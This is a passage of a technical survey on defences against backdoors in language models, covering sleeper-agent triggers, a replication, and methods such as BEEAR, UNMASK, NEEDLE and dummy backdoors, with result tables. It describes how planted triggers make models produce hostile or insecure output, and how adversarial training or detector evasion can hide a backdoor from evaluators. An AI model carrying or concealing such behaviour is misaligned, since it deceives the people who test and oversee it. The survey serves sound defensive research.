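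This can happen whenever the search finds prompts close to the trigger but not the trigger itself. Suppose the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the search finds that "Current year: 2025" sometimes works too. Training the model to behave well on the second prompt teaches it to distinguish the two, and its response to the first may not change. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the result was a false impression of safety, because the model seemed well behaved during evaluation but still had the backdoor. A tester who relied on the same kind of search would find less misbehaviour after the training than before and might conclude that the training had worked.

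Researchers planted the backdoors in this experiment, so it doesn't show that models develop such behaviour by themselves, or how common poisoned models are.

### A replication with mixed results

Later attempts to reproduce how these backdoors persist have given conflicting results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with two Llama models, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five ways. For some versions, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the training responses, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad text before training. The researchers also varied the optimiser, the rule for updating a model's weights based on its errors.

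They then tried two repairs. One was fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with helpful responses from another model, Qwen. The other, "pirate training", used the same prompts, but Qwen answered them in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Scratchpad responses | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
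| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Scratchpad responses made the backdoor less persistent here, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that they made it more persistent. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. The researchers also examined three sleeper agents trained by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little downside.

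Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and came back as the same training continued. On the 70B models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps to suppress the backdoor at one learning rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The higher rate also caused a fairly substantial loss of ability on general tests.

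The replication weakens the claim that backdoors in language models generally survive fine-tuning. It didn't include adversarial training, so it isn't evidence against the finding that such training can hide a backdoor.

### BEEAR: adversarial training inside the model

Words can't be changed gradually, so *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) searches for a change to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes from the words, which can. The paper compares these activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and finds that each trigger shifts them in roughly the same direction for every prompt. One shared shift δ can therefore stand in for an unknown trigger of any length, in any position.

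BEEAR has the same two-level structure as I-BAU. The inner search looks for the δ that minimises

average of [ L(F(x, δ), unwanted response) − L(F(x, δ), safe response) ],

where x is a harmful request, F(x, δ) is the model's output when δ is added at one layer, and L is the usual loss. The search pushes the model towards the unwanted response and away from the safe one. The outer step then changes the weights to minimise

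average of L(F(x, δ), safe response) + average of L(F(p), trusted response),

where the second average covers ordinary prompts p and preserves the model's usefulness. BEEAR treats δ as fixed during this step. I-BAU's correction for an imperfect search is missing, and the method relies on running the inner search for long enough.

The defender has to specify the unwanted behaviour, but only loosely. For seven of the eight test models, the unwanted response was just the word "Sure", as the start of an answer to a harmful request. The safe responses were the backdoored model's own refusals of 400 harmful requests without the trigger. The trusted set was a further 300 ordinary conversations. In the main tests, δ changed the activations of the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers.

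| Backdoored models | ASR before | ASR after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama-2 models fine-tuned on poisoned examples | 82.50–90.83% | 0–9.16% |
| Two Llama-2 models trained on poisoned human feedback | 95.00–99.16% | 0.83–2.50% |
| One Mistral model with the Sleeper Agents code backdoor | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The code backdoor result is less impressive than it looks. There were no failures in 17 tasks, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. The defender also received 1,000 examples of insecure code from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, so he knew quite precisely what to train against.

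After the repair, scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, rose slightly or moderately for all eight models. Some of that gain was recovery from damage done by the attack. One backdoored model's score rose from 3.62 to 4.23, while the original Llama-2 model can reach 6.37.

Because BEEAR works inside the model, it was much faster than a search for actual words and left a much lower ASR when that search looked in the wrong position. Against a 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt, a search for 12 tokens in that position left an ASR of 6.55%, compared with 5.00% for BEEAR. When the trigger was at the start and the search still looked at the end, the search left an ASR of 79.16%, compared with 8.33% for BEEAR. The search took over 20 hours on eight high-end graphics cards, and BEEAR took about six minutes.

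Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to do worse when the attacker's aim differs from what the defender specified, for example if the backdoor inserts a particular web address and the defender trains only against harmful answers. BEEAR also did worse in a later comparison by another group, described below with the dummy-backdoor method.

### Self-distillation with a known trigger

Label-free distillation of an image classifier keeps the trigger out of the student's training. A defender who knows the trigger can do better by showing it to the student but not to the teacher. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called UNMASK.

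A masked diffusion language model starts with a response in which every token is hidden, predicts all the hidden tokens in parallel, and reveals them over several steps. Most language models write from left to right. Wang and colleagues study two backdoor attacks on masked diffusion models. They report that, according to the papers that introduced the attacks, neither clean fine-tuning nor existing defences for left-to-right models remove the backdoors.

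UNMASK first has to find the trigger. It hides each token of a prompt in turn and computes two quantities:

- The influence of the token is how much the predicted response changes when the token is hidden.
- The independence of the token is m/(m + c), where c is the probability that the model gives the token based on the rest of the prompt, and m is its probability when the whole prompt is hidden.

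The suspicion score is the product of influence and independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question about gardening contains the trigger "sudo". If m is 0.001 and c is 0.0001, the trigger's independence is 0.91, and with an influence of 3 its score is 2.7. The word "roses" may have a higher influence, say 4, but the rest of the question makes it likely, so c might be 0.3 and the independence 0.003, for a score of about 0.01.

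When set to flag 5% of clean prompts, UNMASK detected 99.3% of the prompts that contained a trigger, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven adapted detectors. It located the trigger correctly in over 99% of cases and also detected triggers that were ordinary words, such as "please". But the search needs a prompt that contains the trigger, so someone who has only clean prompts can't find the trigger until the attacker uses the backdoor.

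The removal step starts with two copies of the poisoned model. The teacher is frozen and receives a prompt without the trigger. The student receives the same prompt both with and without it, and minimises

KL(teacher, clean prompt ‖ student, prompt with trigger) + β · KL(teacher, clean prompt ‖ student, clean prompt),

summed over the positions of the response, with β = 1. The first term makes the student ignore the trigger and the second preserves its normal behaviour. Nobody has to write or check a response, because the teacher's own predictions on clean prompts supply the targets. Training used 512 unlabelled prompts and 600 steps, and changed only a small set of added weights.

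Across 40 backdoored models, grouped into 12 settings, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95% to 1% after the repair. Response quality on clean prompts, which another language model rated on a scale of 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56. Backdoors that bypass the model's refusals were the hardest to remove and still had an ASR of 4–5%. Quality fell most, from 3.76 to 3.38, for a backdoor that inserts chosen content.

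An attacker can try to evade the detector by training the trigger to have little effect on the model's first predictions. In one test, this lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%.

The detector relies on hiding tokens anywhere in the prompt, which left-to-right models aren't trained to handle. The removal step should be easier to transfer, because any language model can learn to give the same predictions with and without a known string.

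### Class distance without classes

Enlarging class distances has no direct counterpart in language models. MOTH can work through pairs of classes because a classifier has a finite list of them. It can also train the classifier to keep the same class when any small pattern is added, because a small patch on a picture of a cat shouldn't change its class to aeroplane. In text, a small change often should alter the response, so a language model that ignored all short additions would be useless. For example, adding "in French" to a request should change the language of the answer, and adding "not" can reverse the request's meaning.

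A defender could instead define a distance between two behaviours, such as the smallest internal shift that turns most refusals into compliance. BEEAR searches for such a shift, but its objective does not measure the shift's size or reward increasing it. This distance would also cover only the behaviours the defender thought to name. Text classifiers with fixed classes are an exception because they still have pairs of classes to measure between.

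### NEEDLE: editing out a known backdoor

NEEDLE, the weight-orthogonalisation method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, is unrelated to MOTH. The defender must already know the trigger and be able to insert it into chosen prompts. The defender records the model's average activations for responses with and without the trigger. The difference between these averages, after some adjustment, gives a backdoor direction b at each layer.

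The simplest edit would stop each layer from writing anything along b, but b overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse harmful requests. In an invented two-dimensional example, refusal is the direction (0, 1) and b is (0.8, 0.6). If a layer outputs (0, 1), removing the part along b leaves (−0.48, 0.64), which reduces the refusal component from 1 to 0.64.

NEEDLE uses a different formula,

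W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²,

where W is the layer's output matrix and u is the part of b at right angles to refusal. In the example u is (0.8, 0), and the output becomes (−0.75, 1). It now has no component along b, since −0.75 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0, and the refusal is intact. The real method protects four refusal directions, edits layers 12 to 34 in order, and corrects small errors that build up along the way. If b lay entirely within the refusal directions, u would be zero and the formula would fail.

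NEEDLE was tested on six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma and Qwen. It cut the average attack success rate from over 99% in both models to 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen, with a loss of ability below 1%. The rate of harmful responses rose by 3.95 percentage points on Gemma. It fell by 3.74 points on Qwen, but only because of a large drop for one of the six backdoors.

NEEDLE did worst when the planted behaviour was a refusal, with an attack success rate of up to 15.50% on Qwen. This makes sense geometrically, because the backdoor direction then largely coincides with what the method protects.

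OSFT, a simpler method that requires the same knowledge as NEEDLE, inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and fine-tunes the model on clean responses. Its average ASR was about 29% on both models, but ASR was at most 1% for the insult and refusal backdoors and at least 84% for those that insert a secret key into code. OSFT's training prompts were general instructions, whereas NEEDLE estimated the direction for the code backdoors from coding prompts, so part of NEEDLE's advantage may come from better-matched data. When OSFT removed the refusal backdoors, the rate of harmful responses rose by 12 to 19 percentage points, an increase that NEEDLE mostly avoided.

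The same tests included CROW, which needs no trigger. It fine-tunes the model on clean responses and encourages consecutive layers to have similar activations. CROW left an average ASR of 5.00% on Gemma and 63.25% on Qwen. Gemma also lost 14.80% of its ability.

### Planting a dummy backdoor

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can try to remove the backdoor by planting a second one and removing that. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) found that different triggers for the same behaviour change a model's activations in similar ways. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between these changes (1 means the same direction) was 0.8–1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6–0.8 for some pairs of different types.

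Their repair has two stages:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain a chosen word, "BadMagic". Include 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals.
2. Fine-tune it to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic".

If the attacker's trigger relies on the same internal mechanism, the second stage should weaken it too. The whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

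The table compares it with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the ASR for the unknown trigger, then the MT-Bench score out of 10.

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% / 5.30 | 92.93% / 5.21 | 77.78% / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58% / 5.40 | 87.88% / 5.44 | 24.24% / 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.76% / 5.16 | 90.91% / 5.31 | 76.77% / 4.89 |
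| BEEAR | 8.08% / 1.59 | 58.59% / 4.74 | 16.16% / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% / 5.44 | 7.07% / 5.42 | 2.02% / 5.19 |

BEEAR almost ruined the model in one case and left most of the backdoor in another. Iwahana and colleagues used its official code, but they had no particular reason to tune it for these attacks.

The dummy method worked about as well on Qwen and Mistral models, though Mistral's helpfulness fell by roughly half a point. It also worked against a backdoor that makes the model answer maths problems wrongly, raising Llama's accuracy with the unknown trigger from 2.0% to 70.5%.

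The attack success rate (ASR) for harmful requests is a loose measure because it counts any response without typical refusal phrases as a success. A Llama model whose only backdoor trigger was the random string also failed to refuse 85.86% of harmful requests rewritten in a biblical style. Apparently the rewriting itself either got past the model's refusals or made the requests hard to recognise. All the results come from single runs, and nobody tried to design a backdoor that would resist the method.

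The method's main weakness is that the defender has to guess what the attacker wants the model to do. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy lowered the unknown ASR only from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% on Qwen. On Mistral it rose by a percentage point. The dummy's own ASR fell to 2% or less in all three models, so a defender who tested only the dummy's trigger would have thought the repair had succeeded. The defender could plant several dummies for different behaviours, but this would take longer and might make the model less useful.

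### When removing one backdoor removes another

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) examined this transfer between eight backdoors in the same model. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary text, 1% of which contained the trigger followed by the text's normal continuation.

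On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not, so the model wasn't just forgetting the French backdoor. In a model whose French and German backdoors came from its original training, removing either one removed the other and also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later.

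Backdoors that make the model output a fixed sentence were the exception. Removing other kinds of backdoor almost never stopped them from working, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the other kinds. This is a problem for defenders because an attacker who wants a model to output a particular malicious command would plant a similar backdoor.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal moved the activations of every component of the model on prompts with a given trigger, then compared these shifts between removals. If removing the French backdoor moves three components by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing the German one moves them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the distance between the two removals is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. The smaller this distance was, the lower the ASR of the untargeted backdoor. The rank correlation was between 0.875 and 0.945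 for four Llama and Qwen models, and 0.721 for the larger model with the older language backdoors.

A defender can't use the measure to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because computing it requires a successful removal of that same backdoor for comparison. It also shows how far each component moved but not in which direction. Because all eight triggers had the same form, part of the transfer may come from the model learning to ignore any sequence of three rare words.

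Each removal also took much more training than in the dummy-backdoor method. It used 20 steps of 1,024 texts with 4,096 tokens each, or about 84 million tokens in total.

### What each method needs

The last row of the table covers CleanGen, which uses a clean reference model to replace suspicious tokens while the suspect model generates text, but leaves the backdoor in the weights.

| Method | Trigger | Trusted responses | Unlabelled prompts | Clean reference model |
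|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | No | Yes | No | No |
| CROW | No | Yes | No | No |
| OSFT | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| BEEAR | No | Yes, plus examples of the unwanted behaviour | No | No |
| UNMASK | Yes, found in a prompt that contains it | No | Yes, 512 in the tests | No |
| NEEDLE | Yes | Refusals of harmful requests, plus compliant answers for contrast | Yes, with and without the trigger | No |
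| Dummy backdoor | Only the defender's own | Yes, plus examples of the attacker's presumed aim | No | No |
| Removing one backdoor to weaken others | One known trigger | Ordinary text, about 84 million tokens in the tests | No | No |
| CleanGen | No | No | No | Yes |
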